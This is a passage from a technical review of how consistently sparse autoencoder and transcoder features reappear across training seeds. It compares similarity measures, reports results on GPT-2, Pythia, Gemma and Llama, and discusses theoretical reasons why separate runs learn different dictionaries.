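EV(a → s) = ‖PₐXₛ‖² / ‖Xₛ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The score is the share of run s's directions, by squared length, that lies within the subspace from run a.

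The table below shows the results of each kind of comparison for the simple cases above. The figures for the plane are for neighbouring features, on the assumption that activations are spread evenly in all directions. The last column uses every direction the first group spans.

| Case | Cosine of directions | Activation similarity | Firing overlap | Share within the other's subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
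| Same direction, one fires on weak inputs and one on strong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Directions at right angles, always fire together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four features on a plane, turned by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 1 |

Subspace scores are easy to inflate. An SAE usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, so a whole dictionary normally spans the activation space, and any two such dictionaries would get a perfect score. The comparison is informative only for smaller groups of features or for a small r. Even then, some overlap is expected by chance, because an r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains on average r/d of the squared length of a random direction.

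A related method, SVCCA, reduces two sets of data to their main dimensions, then finds weighted combinations in one set that correlate with combinations in the other. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) pairs features from two seeds by cosine similarity, then applies SVCCA to the paired features. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, the pairs had an average cosine of 0.9 and an SVCCA score of 0.92. The average cosine may be somewhat too high because several features could share a partner.

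Gerasimov and colleagues use subspaces to study features that almost never reappear. They first estimate how many dimensions such a group really occupies with the effective rank,

ER = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values in the ratio 9 to 1 give about 1.4. In a layer of GPT-2 with 768 dimensions, the unstable features had an effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 times 768, compared with about 0.8 for equally large groups of stable features.

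That is still some 450 to 500 dimensions, enough to contain around 60% of a random direction by chance, so a high overlap score alone would be weak evidence that the runs share a subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues also computed how well the top r directions from a run capture that run's own unstable features, and found that the directions from another run do almost as well. This is much better evidence of a shared subspace, but it doesn't match any single feature to a counterpart in another run.

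## How much SAE features change with the seed

Estimates of the share of SAE features that reappear under a new seed vary from about 30% to more than 90%. Some of this variation comes from the choice of measure, but the SAEs also differ in how many features they have, how they enforce sparsity and how much text they were trained on.

### The main experiments

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on activations from one of Pythia-160M's MLPs, using 8 billion tokens of text. An MLP is a block of neurons inside each layer of a language model. Only the initial weights differed between runs. Under the strict rule, which requires a match in both the encoder and the decoder, two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%.

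Comparing only two SAEs can't show whether an unmatched feature is peculiar to one run or merely missing from the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of the features in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each comparison, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would have had no match in all eight. Some features must therefore be far more likely to recur than others. The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This suggests that some features would remain unmatched however many SAEs were trained, although nine runs are few for such a forecast.

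Some of the unmatched features have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature from texts that activate it, then use the description to predict which other texts would activate it. One feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and predictions based on its description were correct 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Its description was vague, about characters inside longer words, and predictions based on it were little better than guessing. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast. On average, features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions.

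Gerasimov and colleagues used many more runs, with 96 TopK SAEs in their main experiment. Each was trained on a middle layer of GPT-2 with 16,384 features, k = 64, and 1 billion tokens. Again, only the initial weights differed. With the cut-offs at 95% and 5% of the other runs, about 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, but this isn't directly comparable with the 42% on Pythia-160M because their matching rule is looser.

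The descriptions of stable and unstable features also differed. A typical unstable feature responds to the letters "Tor" at the start of words, and a typical stable one responds to the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable 88% of the time.

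Song and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that separate runs can agree well if researchers choose the type of SAE and its settings carefully. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M's residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. With three seeds, TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.82. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and two seeds, they reached 0.79.

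A PW-MCC of 0.82 is an average, so it doesn't mean that 82% of features are shared. Still, cosine similarity seems to track meaning in these SAEs. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the descriptions of matched features were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, 83% of the total, averaged 8.3, while pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7.

### Rare features change most

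Song and colleagues also grouped the matched features of two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by how often they fire:

| Activations per million tokens | Number of features | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

One likely reason is the difference in the number of training examples per feature. These SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, so a feature in the lowest group would fire only about 50 to 1,200 times during training, compared with at least 13 million times for a feature in the highest group.

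But frequency doesn't reliably predict how well a single feature will match across seeds. Similarity varies widely within each of the lower-frequency groups, with a standard deviation of almost 0.3, so many rare features match well. In the SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, the features that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other runs and the rarest had none, but the trend between these extremes was uneven. Many features with no counterparts fired more often than the average feature with eight.

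Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. A rate of 0.18% is about 1,800 activations per million tokens, which would put a feature in the second-highest group of the table. A few very active features may have raised that average, but if they didn't, a lack of examples can't be the main reason that unstable features fail to reappear.

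The pattern matters for audits, which often look for unusual behaviour. Song and colleagues warn that features for minority groups or for languages with little training text may be less consistent across runs, so researchers who trust only consistent features could overlook them.

### TopK against ReLU

Researchers disagree about whether ReLU or TopK SAEs are more stable across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 share more features than TopK SAEs do, even at the same sparsity. They also cite earlier studies in which ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features, though those SAEs had fewer features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more stable, but Song and colleagues found the opposite on two language models.

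In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared ReLU SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest coefficients across a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more features than others. Each figure from the study is the share of features that, under the strict rule, an SAE trained on 50 million tokens has in common with one trained on 500 million.

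| Study | Network | Measure | TopK or BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Stable features | 52% | 81% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Strictly shared features | 29% | 47% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | PW-MCC | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | PW-MCC | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The disagreement may come partly from the measures. Moderate matches raise PW-MCC, while the other two measures count only matches above 0.7. On the language model Qwen3-8B, Ghosh and colleagues found that lowering the threshold reversed the ranking. At 0.7, ReLU SAEs had more shared features than BatchTopK SAEs (30% against 18%), but at 0.5 they had fewer (41% against 49%). But on Pythia-160M, ReLU SAEs had more shared features at every threshold tested.

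Differences in the measures don't fully account for the differences in the results, so the SAEs themselves must also have differed in how well they agreed across runs. In the GPT-2 experiment, 81% of the ReLU features had a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs. Unless many of these features matched the same feature in another run, the PW-MCC of those SAEs must be at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.54. Song and colleagues measured only 0.47 for ReLU SAEs of the same width on Pythia-160M.

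Dead features are one possible reason. In the ReLU SAEs of Song and colleagues, the most common similarity between matched features was close to zero, which they attribute to dead features. PW-MCC gives dead features the same weight as living ones. If the living features of a ReLU SAE matched as well as those of the TopK SAE, with an average similarity of 0.82, and the dead ones averaged 0.1, about half of the features would have to be dead to bring the score down to 0.47. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss, so their SAEs probably had fewer dead features.

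The choice of settings also matters. Song and colleagues tried six settings for each SAE type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia-160M, the best TopK setting was the smallest k they tried, 20, and the best ReLU setting was the strongest penalty, 0.06. A stronger penalty might have raised the ReLU score. On Gemma 2 2B, both best settings were well inside the range they tried, and TopK still scored clearly higher.

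Choosing settings in this way also leaves the two types with different levels of sparsity. Song and colleagues' best TopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B used 80 features per token, and their best ReLU SAE had a penalty of 0.03. Ghosh and colleagues used the same range of penalties on the same layer, and their smaller ReLU SAEs used about 1,290 features per token at a penalty of 0.012 and about 910 at 0.015. At 0.03, Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE may therefore have used several times as many features per token as their TopK SAE.

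More active features usually mean less stability. Paulo and Belrose found that raising k reduces the share of features that two TopK SAEs have in common, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. They also report explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

| SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
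|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At about the same sparsity (62 and 64 active features), the share of features that are stable is 29 percentage points higher for ReLU than for TopK, but ReLU reconstructs the activations less well. At about the same explained variance (0.856 and 0.862), the difference is about 15 points. Worse reconstruction might therefore account for about half of ReLU's advantage on GPT-2. TopK's hard limit on the number of active features could account for the rest. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature instead of using such a limit, reconstructs as well as TopK with k = 80 and has a larger share of stable features.

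Song and colleagues report no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency in their own SAEs. They also tested TopK and ReLU SAEs on artificial data built from 16 known directions. The TopK SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. But they gave the TopK SAEs the true number of active directions, which nobody knows for a language model.

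None of these studies applied both kinds of measure to the same TopK and ReLU SAEs, so it's still unclear how much each cause contributes. The network may matter too. In Song and colleagues' experiments, JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia-160M but 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B, where only TopK scored higher. A ranking from one network and one set of settings may therefore not hold for another.

### More data

Longer training makes runs more similar, but the effect weakens as training continues. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of common features grows with training time. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell quickly at first, reached about 10% at 1 billion tokens, and levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable features was still growing at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly.

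Ghosh and colleagues studied smaller amounts of data and compared the features with other measures of quality. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Training tokens | Same partner in encoder and decoder matchings | Strictly shared with the 500-million-token SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction hardly changed with more training. Ghosh and colleagues measured it with a score that is 1 if the language model predicts text as well from the SAE's reconstructions as from the original activations. On average, the score was only 0.007 lower after 5 million tokens than after 500 million, and 0.002 lower after 50 million. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction could stop training when almost none of the features had settled.

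At 5 million tokens, two thirds of the features already had the same partner in both matchings, although the average cosine similarity between decoder directions was only 0.45. Many features evidently have a recognizable counterpart long before their decoder directions are close.

These figures may not apply to runs with different seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from unrelated weights, so they probably started from the same ones. If so, SAEs with different seeds would probably agree even less. Starting from the same initial weights could also favour ReLU in the comparison with BatchTopK, because features that rarely fire may stay close to their initial values.

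Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed partly explains why earlier work could match features between SAEs on neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models.

### Wider dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose found that the share of common features falls as the number of features grows, and concluded that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". Gerasimov and colleagues tested three widths on three layers of each of three language models and found a less regular pattern. These are some of their results for the smallest and largest widths:

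| Network and layer | Stable, 16,384 features | Stable, 65,536 features | Unstable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 39% | 22% | 9% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 43% | 3% | 4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 63% | 14% | 5% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 32% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56% | 48% | 1% | 2% |

The share of stable features fell in seven of the nine layers, which broadly fits the trend Paulo and Belrose describe, but it rose sharply in layer 4 of Pythia-160M. Small differences may mean little, because for layer 7 of GPT-2 this set of experiments gave 45% stable features, while the main experiment gave 52% with the same width and k.

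The larger dictionary had more stable features than the smaller one in all nine layers, even where the stable share was lower. In layer 10 of GPT-2, the share fell from 48% to 43%, but the number of stable features rose from about 7,900 to about 28,000. Some of the additional features may be near-duplicates, since Gerasimov and colleagues allow several features to match the same partner.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this growth is expected. In their theory, a small SAE learns the most common features in the data, and a larger one keeps these and adds rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match above 0.7 in every one of the five larger SAEs. When they compared activations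 instead of directions, 60% matched for one embedding model and 66% for the other.

These figures concern changes in width, not seed, so they don't contradict the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose reported. The 70% is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary. The same small set of features could appear at every width even if most features in a large SAE changed with the seed. Peng and colleagues also increased k for the larger SAEs, because their theory requires a suitable level of sparsity.

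Part of the same core seems to remain when the training text changes. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions had a match. With principal component analysis, at most 15% had a match, and the share was usually close to zero. Features that were common in both collections were more likely to match.

### Features that copy a neuron

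A study of transcoders suggests what some of the reproducible features are. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron in the MLP. They counted these features in transcoders of different widths, along with the features that had a close match in a run with another seed:

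| Features in the transcoder | Matched in another seed | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

At the smallest width, 78% of the matched features are neuron features. About 94% of neuron features have a match in the other run, compared with about 9% of the remaining features. The neurons are a fixed part of the network, so they are the same in every run. Neuron features also fire more than ten times as often as others on average, which may contribute to their stability.

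Shabalin and Piotrowski go further and state that only neuron features recur across seeds, but their counts for wide transcoders don't support this. With 1 million features, slightly more than half of the matched features are not neuron features. There are 11,500 of these, which is only about 1% of the non-neuron features in the dictionary.

In an extreme example from the table, making the transcoder about 30 times as wide more than doubles the number of matched features but cuts their share from about 30% to about 2%. Wide dictionaries may be worth training for the extra reproducible features, but a randomly chosen feature from one is much less likely to have a counterpart.

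It is uncertain how far these results apply to SAEs. An SAE trained on the residual stream combines the output of many layers, so there is no single set of neurons whose directions it could copy. The neuron features were also common mainly in the second half of the models Shabalin and Piotrowski studied.

### When the network is retrained

All of these experiments train several dictionaries on the same network. If researchers retrain the network too, the axes of activation space change, so they have to compare features by their activations instead of their directions.

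In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), one of the papers that made SAEs popular, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained two small language models with the same design but different seeds, then learned a dictionary for each. Many features in one dictionary had a close counterpart in the other, including a feature for Arabic script, and features generally agreed better across the two models than neurons did. They took this as evidence of universality, the idea that separately trained networks learn the same features. However, Arabic script is an easy case because it is so unlike the other text that almost any good dictionary should have a feature for it.

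Peng and colleagues compared embedding models from Google and Nvidia, which differ in much more than their seed, including the length of the vectors they produce. Between the SAEs with 131,072 features, about 11,000 features (8% of each dictionary) had activations with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had a correlation of at least 0.5. The shared features include specific subjects, such as mechanical bearings and trade tariffs, so the agreement isn't limited to obvious differences like the script of a text.

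Neither comparison can separate the effect of the network from that of the SAE. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, use a design that could, studying small networks that learn to solve physics equations, such as the heat equation. For each of six equations, they trained three networks from different seeds and three SAEs on each network, for a total of 54 SAEs. Differences among the three SAEs on one network show how much the SAE's seed matters. If SAEs on different networks agree less than SAEs on the same network, the networks are the likely cause.

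Physical quantities also provide a standard of comparison that doesn't depend on any network. Patil and colleagues compute quantities such as the steepness of the solution from independent reference solutions, then look for the feature whose activation correlates best with each quantity. The highest correlation was 0.951. If features from two networks both had that correlation with the same quantity, their correlation with each other would be at least 2 × 0.951² − 1, or about 0.81. If both correlations were 0.7, the minimum would be about −0.02, so two features can both follow a quantity fairly well and still be uncorrelated with each other.

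## Why separate runs learn different dictionaries

For some data, only one dictionary fits perfectly, apart from the order and scale of its features, so any two runs that reach a perfect fit must agree. Mathematicians have found conditions that guarantee this. Each condition that real activations fail to meet is a possible reason for runs to disagree. Runs can also disagree because training never reaches the best answer.

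### When only one dictionary fits

Suppose that every activation x is a weighted sum of at most k directions from a true dictionary D. In symbols, x = Df, where the code f has at most k nonzero entries. The spark condition requires different codes to give different activations:

if Df = Df′, and f and f′ each have at most k nonzero entries, then f = f′

Two such codes can use up to 2k features between them, so the condition holds exactly when no direction in any group of 2k is a weighted sum of the others. A dictionary can satisfy this condition even if it has more features than the space has dimensions.

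Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition and enough data leave only one answer. For a dictionary of n features, there is a set of

N = k · C(n, k)²

codes that is always sufficient, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. Suppose that a dictionary satisfying the spark condition turns these codes into activations. Any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the activations with at most k features each must then be the same dictionary, reordered and rescaled.

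For example, when k = 2, activations that combine features 1 and 2 fill a plane. A second dictionary is also limited to two features per activation, so with enough examples, some pair of its features must span the same plane. Another pair must span the plane of features 1 and 3. These two planes meet only along the direction of feature 1. Repeating this argument for all pairs shows that the second dictionary must have a feature along each original direction.

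To apply the theorem to TopK SAEs, Song and colleagues add a condition on the encoder. If D turns a code into an activation, the encoder must turn that activation back into the same code. They prove that this implies the spark condition, because if two codes gave the same activation, the encoder could return only one of them. The full list of assumptions is demanding:

| Assumption | Why it matters | Real activations |
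|---|---|---|
| Each activation is a sum of at most k directions | Other structure has no single correct sparse description | Probably true only approximately |
| The spark condition holds | Otherwise one activation can have two codes | Fails if many features share a small subspace |
| The data contain enough combinations of features | Two features that always appear together could be replaced by mixtures of the two | Rare features appear in few combinations |
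| Reconstruction is perfect | Imperfect dictionaries can be wrong in different ways | False, since the main TopK SAEs on GPT-2 explain 89% of the variance |
| The dictionary has the right size | Spare or missing features leave room for choice | Nobody knows the right size |

The amount of data in the theorem is also far more than anyone could collect. For an SAE with 16,384 features and k = 64, N has more than 360 digits. Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 examples of each combination are enough if the codes are random, but for this SAE that is still a number with more than 180 digits. These amounts are sufficient but not necessary, and they note that less seems to be enough in experiments. In the small artificial dataset on which TopK SAEs recovered 16 known directions almost perfectly, k was 3, so there were 560 combinations. For that dataset, 2,240 random examples would be enough, and Song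 and colleagues used 50,000.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxes several of the assumptions. If the reconstruction error is small enough, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it. The data also don't need to include every combination of features. For example, 100 features could be arranged in a 10 by 10 grid, with the ten rows and ten columns as the only combinations. Each feature is the only one that its row and column share, which is enough to identify it, given enough examples of each combination. If the learned dictionary has 105 features instead of 100, the theorem still guarantees recovery of 95 of the original ones. This partial recovery looks more like what SAEs do in practice, though nobody has shown that their errors are small enough for the guarantee to apply.

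Real SAEs probably violate the spark condition. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that most SAEs allow only positive coefficients and often learn pairs of nearly opposite directions as a result. If such a pair were exactly opposite, turning both features on equally would give the same activation as turning both off. But a dictionary can violate the condition and still be unique, as in an example from Garfinkle and Hillar where the directions that depend on one another never appear together in the data. Nelson and colleagues therefore propose a condition that covers only the combinations of features that occur in the data. Researchers can check this condition on a trained SAE.

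Other theorems cover special cases. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* covers the case where the number of features is unknown and the goal is to find the smallest set that fits. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* covers data so sparse that nearly every activation contains a single feature. Hillar and Sommer's theorem describes perfect solutions but does not establish whether training will find one.

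### Too many features or too few

Song and colleagues used artificial data to study dictionaries of the wrong size. They made each activation by summing eight randomly chosen directions with random weights, then trained TopK SAEs from five seeds. They scored each SAE against the true directions the way PW-MCC compares two SAEs.

| True directions | Features in each SAE | Score against the true directions | Score between runs (PW-MCC) |
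|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 80 spare features, each run finds nearly all the true directions but uses the remaining features differently. Suppose there are two true directions, P and Q, at right angles, and each SAE has three features. One run might learn P twice and Q once, and another might learn P once and Q twice. Both runs have found both directions, but one-to-one matching has to pair a P with a Q, so PW-MCC is only 0.67. Song and colleagues found many such near-duplicates in their SAEs.

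The two scores also average over different features. The score against the true directions includes only the 80 best-matched features, while PW-MCC includes all 160. If 80 features matched between runs with an average of 0.95, the other 80 would need to average 0.59 for a PW-MCC of 0.77. Most of the disagreement could be among those other 80 features.

With too few features, each run has to leave out most of the true directions or blend several into one, and both scores fall. The 0.75 may not be much better than chance. In closely related experiments with almost the same scores, the activations had only 20 dimensions. If they did here too, even a random direction would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.67 with the nearest of the 800 true ones.

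Language adds a further difficulty, because some concepts are far more common than others. Song and colleagues simulated this by dividing 800 directions into ten groups of 80 and making the most common group ten times as frequent as the rarest. An SAE with 80 features gave each group a share of those features roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.34, rather than to the frequency itself. By this rule, the most common group gets about 36 features and the rarest fewer than two, a ratio of about 22 to 1.

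An SAE can therefore have spare features for common subjects and too few for rare ones. In a larger test with 400,000 true directions and 1,000 features, features that fired more often generally matched better between runs, as they do on real language models.

### Many dictionaries for the same subspace

Runs can disagree even about common concepts, and even when the dictionary has enough features. Suppose that some of the data lie evenly around a circle. Dictionary A has three directions in the plane of the circle, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Dictionary B has the same three directions turned by 60 degrees, so they point to 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every point on the circle lies on or between two neighbouring directions of each dictionary, and a sum of those two with non-negative coefficients reaches it exactly. For the point at 30 degrees, the coefficients are:

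| Dictionary | Larger coefficient | Smaller coefficient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 on the direction at 0° | 0.58 on the direction at 120° | 0 |
| B | 1.15 on the direction at 60° | 0.58 on the direction at 300° | 0 |

Individual points may have larger coefficients in one dictionary than in the other, but the averages over the circle are equal. The seed therefore determines which dictionary a run learns, as it does with the four features rotated by 45 degrees.

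The two dictionaries span the same plane, but every direction in A is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in B. The best cosine is always 0.5, below the usual threshold of 0.7, so a count of matches would be zero and understate the similarity. PW-MCC would overstate it. Each direction in B is exactly opposite one in A, and PW-MCC ignores signs, so the score would be 1.

A turn of 60 degrees is the worst case. If each seed turned the three directions by a random angle, the best cosine would be above 0.7 about three quarters of the time. The result also depends on the data being evenly spread. If all the points lay along three rays from the centre, only one set of three directions, the rays themselves, could describe each point with a single feature.

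Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features arise in this way. Their comparison of subspaces supports this, and so does a simple classifier trained to recognize unstable features from their decoder directions alone. The classifier worked almost as well on a different run as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score of about 0.7 in both cases (a perfect classifier scores 1). Unstable features therefore tend to lie in the same part of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions change.

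To test whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 directions. They chose 80 of these freely and put the other 20 in a single plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary violates the spark condition. They trained TopK SAEs on the data from several seeds. The 80 free directions reappeared in almost every run, while features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The subspace spanned by those features was still much more similar between runs than expected by chance.

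The SAEs seem to have missed information in these data. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations for which only one unstable feature was active and added the reconstruction error back to that feature's contribution. The results clustered around the planted directions, so averaging each cluster partly recovered the 20 directions, though this required knowing how many to look for. When they put the recovered directions into the SAE and retrained its encoder, reconstruction did not improve. In this example, the SAE's objective does little to favor the true directions, even though they stand out in the data.

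Unstable features also contribute little to reconstruction on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen stable features from an SAE and compared this with removing four times as many unstable ones, since unstable features fire less often. Removing the unstable features hardly changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones lowered it substantially. GPT-2's next-token predictions followed the same pattern when its activations were replaced with the reconstructions from the reduced SAE.

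One explanation is that the unstable features lie in directions along which the activations vary little. Errors in these directions add little to the squared error, so different choices of these features give similar losses. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a loss that gives these directions more weight. It could reduce the share of unstable features, but it made reconstruction much worse.

The masking results are averages, so they don't show that every unstable feature is unimportant. A feature that fires on a few dangerous requests would hardly affect average reconstruction, but it could matter a great deal to an auditor. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that they have shown one way instability can arise, which may not explain every unstable feature. The real subspace also has hundreds of dimensions, so it is much more complicated than a plane.

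### Concepts that lie on curves

Language models may contain shapes like this circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that language models represent many concepts as manifolds (curves or curved surfaces) rather than single directions. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours form a curved surface. Gradually moving an activation from the average for one value of a concept to the average for the next changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

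Bhalla and colleagues describe several ways for an SAE to represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans a subspace that contains the whole curve, and their coefficients give the position along it. In tiling, each feature covers only a stretch of the curve. Tiling can be clean, with few features active at any point, or it can be dilution, where many overlapping features fire and no small group is enough.

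One study trained five types of SAE on a Llama layer and measured how many features each needed to reconstruct a curve. The count was well above the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, for example, most SAEs had some features that tracked the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others that tracked the decade.

Both capture and tiling involve arbitrary choices. In capture, the features can rotate within the subspace, as in the circle example, and in tiling, the boundaries between features can move. One run might have a feature for temperatures from 10 to 20 degrees, while another has features for 5 to 15 and 15 to 25 degrees. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this accounts for much of the instability others have reported, because different starting values can lead to different but equally valid descriptions of the same shape.

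The explanation should apply less to concepts with natural divisions, such as the days of the week, than to concepts without obvious boundaries, such as temperature and colour. Activations for the days of the week cluster around seven points, which favours learning one SAE feature per day, and Bhalla and colleagues found features selective for individual days.

It should also be possible to find the same curves in separate runs even if the features differ. Bhalla and colleagues group features with an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that estimates whether each pair of features tends to fire together or exclude each other, after removing the effects of all the others. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The explanation would gain strong support if such groups recurred across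 seeds more reliably than the individual features in them.

### Errors made by the encoder

A dictionary can also go wrong because the encoder estimates the coefficients inaccurately during training. The encoder computes all the coefficients in one pass. Suppose two features have directions with a cosine of 0.5, and the encoder measures each by its dot product with the activation. If only one feature is present, with a coefficient of 1, the encoder computes 1 for that feature and 0.5 for the absent one. Subtracting 0.5 from both values removes the false signal but also halves the true one.

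With two features, the encoder could learn other weights that cancel the overlap. With more features than dimensions, it can't cancel every overlap at once. A slower method searches for the best coefficients separately for each activation:

minimize ½‖x − Dz − c‖² + λ Σ zᵢ, with every zᵢ ≥ 0

Choi, Lim and colleagues measured how much the one-pass encoder loses in *Beyond SAEs* (2026). They made artificial 768-dimensional activations, each by adding about 60 directions from a true dictionary, and used dictionaries of four sizes. After training SAEs on these data, they held each learned dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder's coefficients with those from the slower search. In the table, dictionary recovery is the average cosine between the learned and true directions, and coefficient recovery is the average correlation between the estimated and true coefficients.

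| SAE | True directions | Dictionary recovery | Coefficient recovery, encoder | Coefficient recovery, slower search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the dictionary was good, most of the remaining error in the coefficients came from the encoder, but better coefficients hardly helped when the dictionary was poor. The comparison between the encoder and the slower search isn't quite fair for the ReLU SAE with 9,216 true directions, because the search used about 93 features per activation and the encoder used about 63.

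Encoder errors could plausibly make dictionaries differ, though this experiment can't show that because the dictionary was already fixed. For each activation, training moves direction dⱼ in proportion to zⱼ(x − x̂). If the encoder gives a feature a positive coefficient when it is absent, training moves the feature's direction to fit an unrelated activation. The encoder starts from random weights, so its errors will differ between runs.

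Choi and colleagues tested the connection by using the slower search throughout training, along with some other changes. On artificial data, this recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including some where ordinary SAEs failed. The other changes seem to matter too. With the slower search alone on Pythia-160M, the average cosine between runs was 0.29, and almost 80% of the features were dead. Correcting the coefficients for the shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty raised the average to 0.84. On CLIP, the slower search alone reached 0.84.

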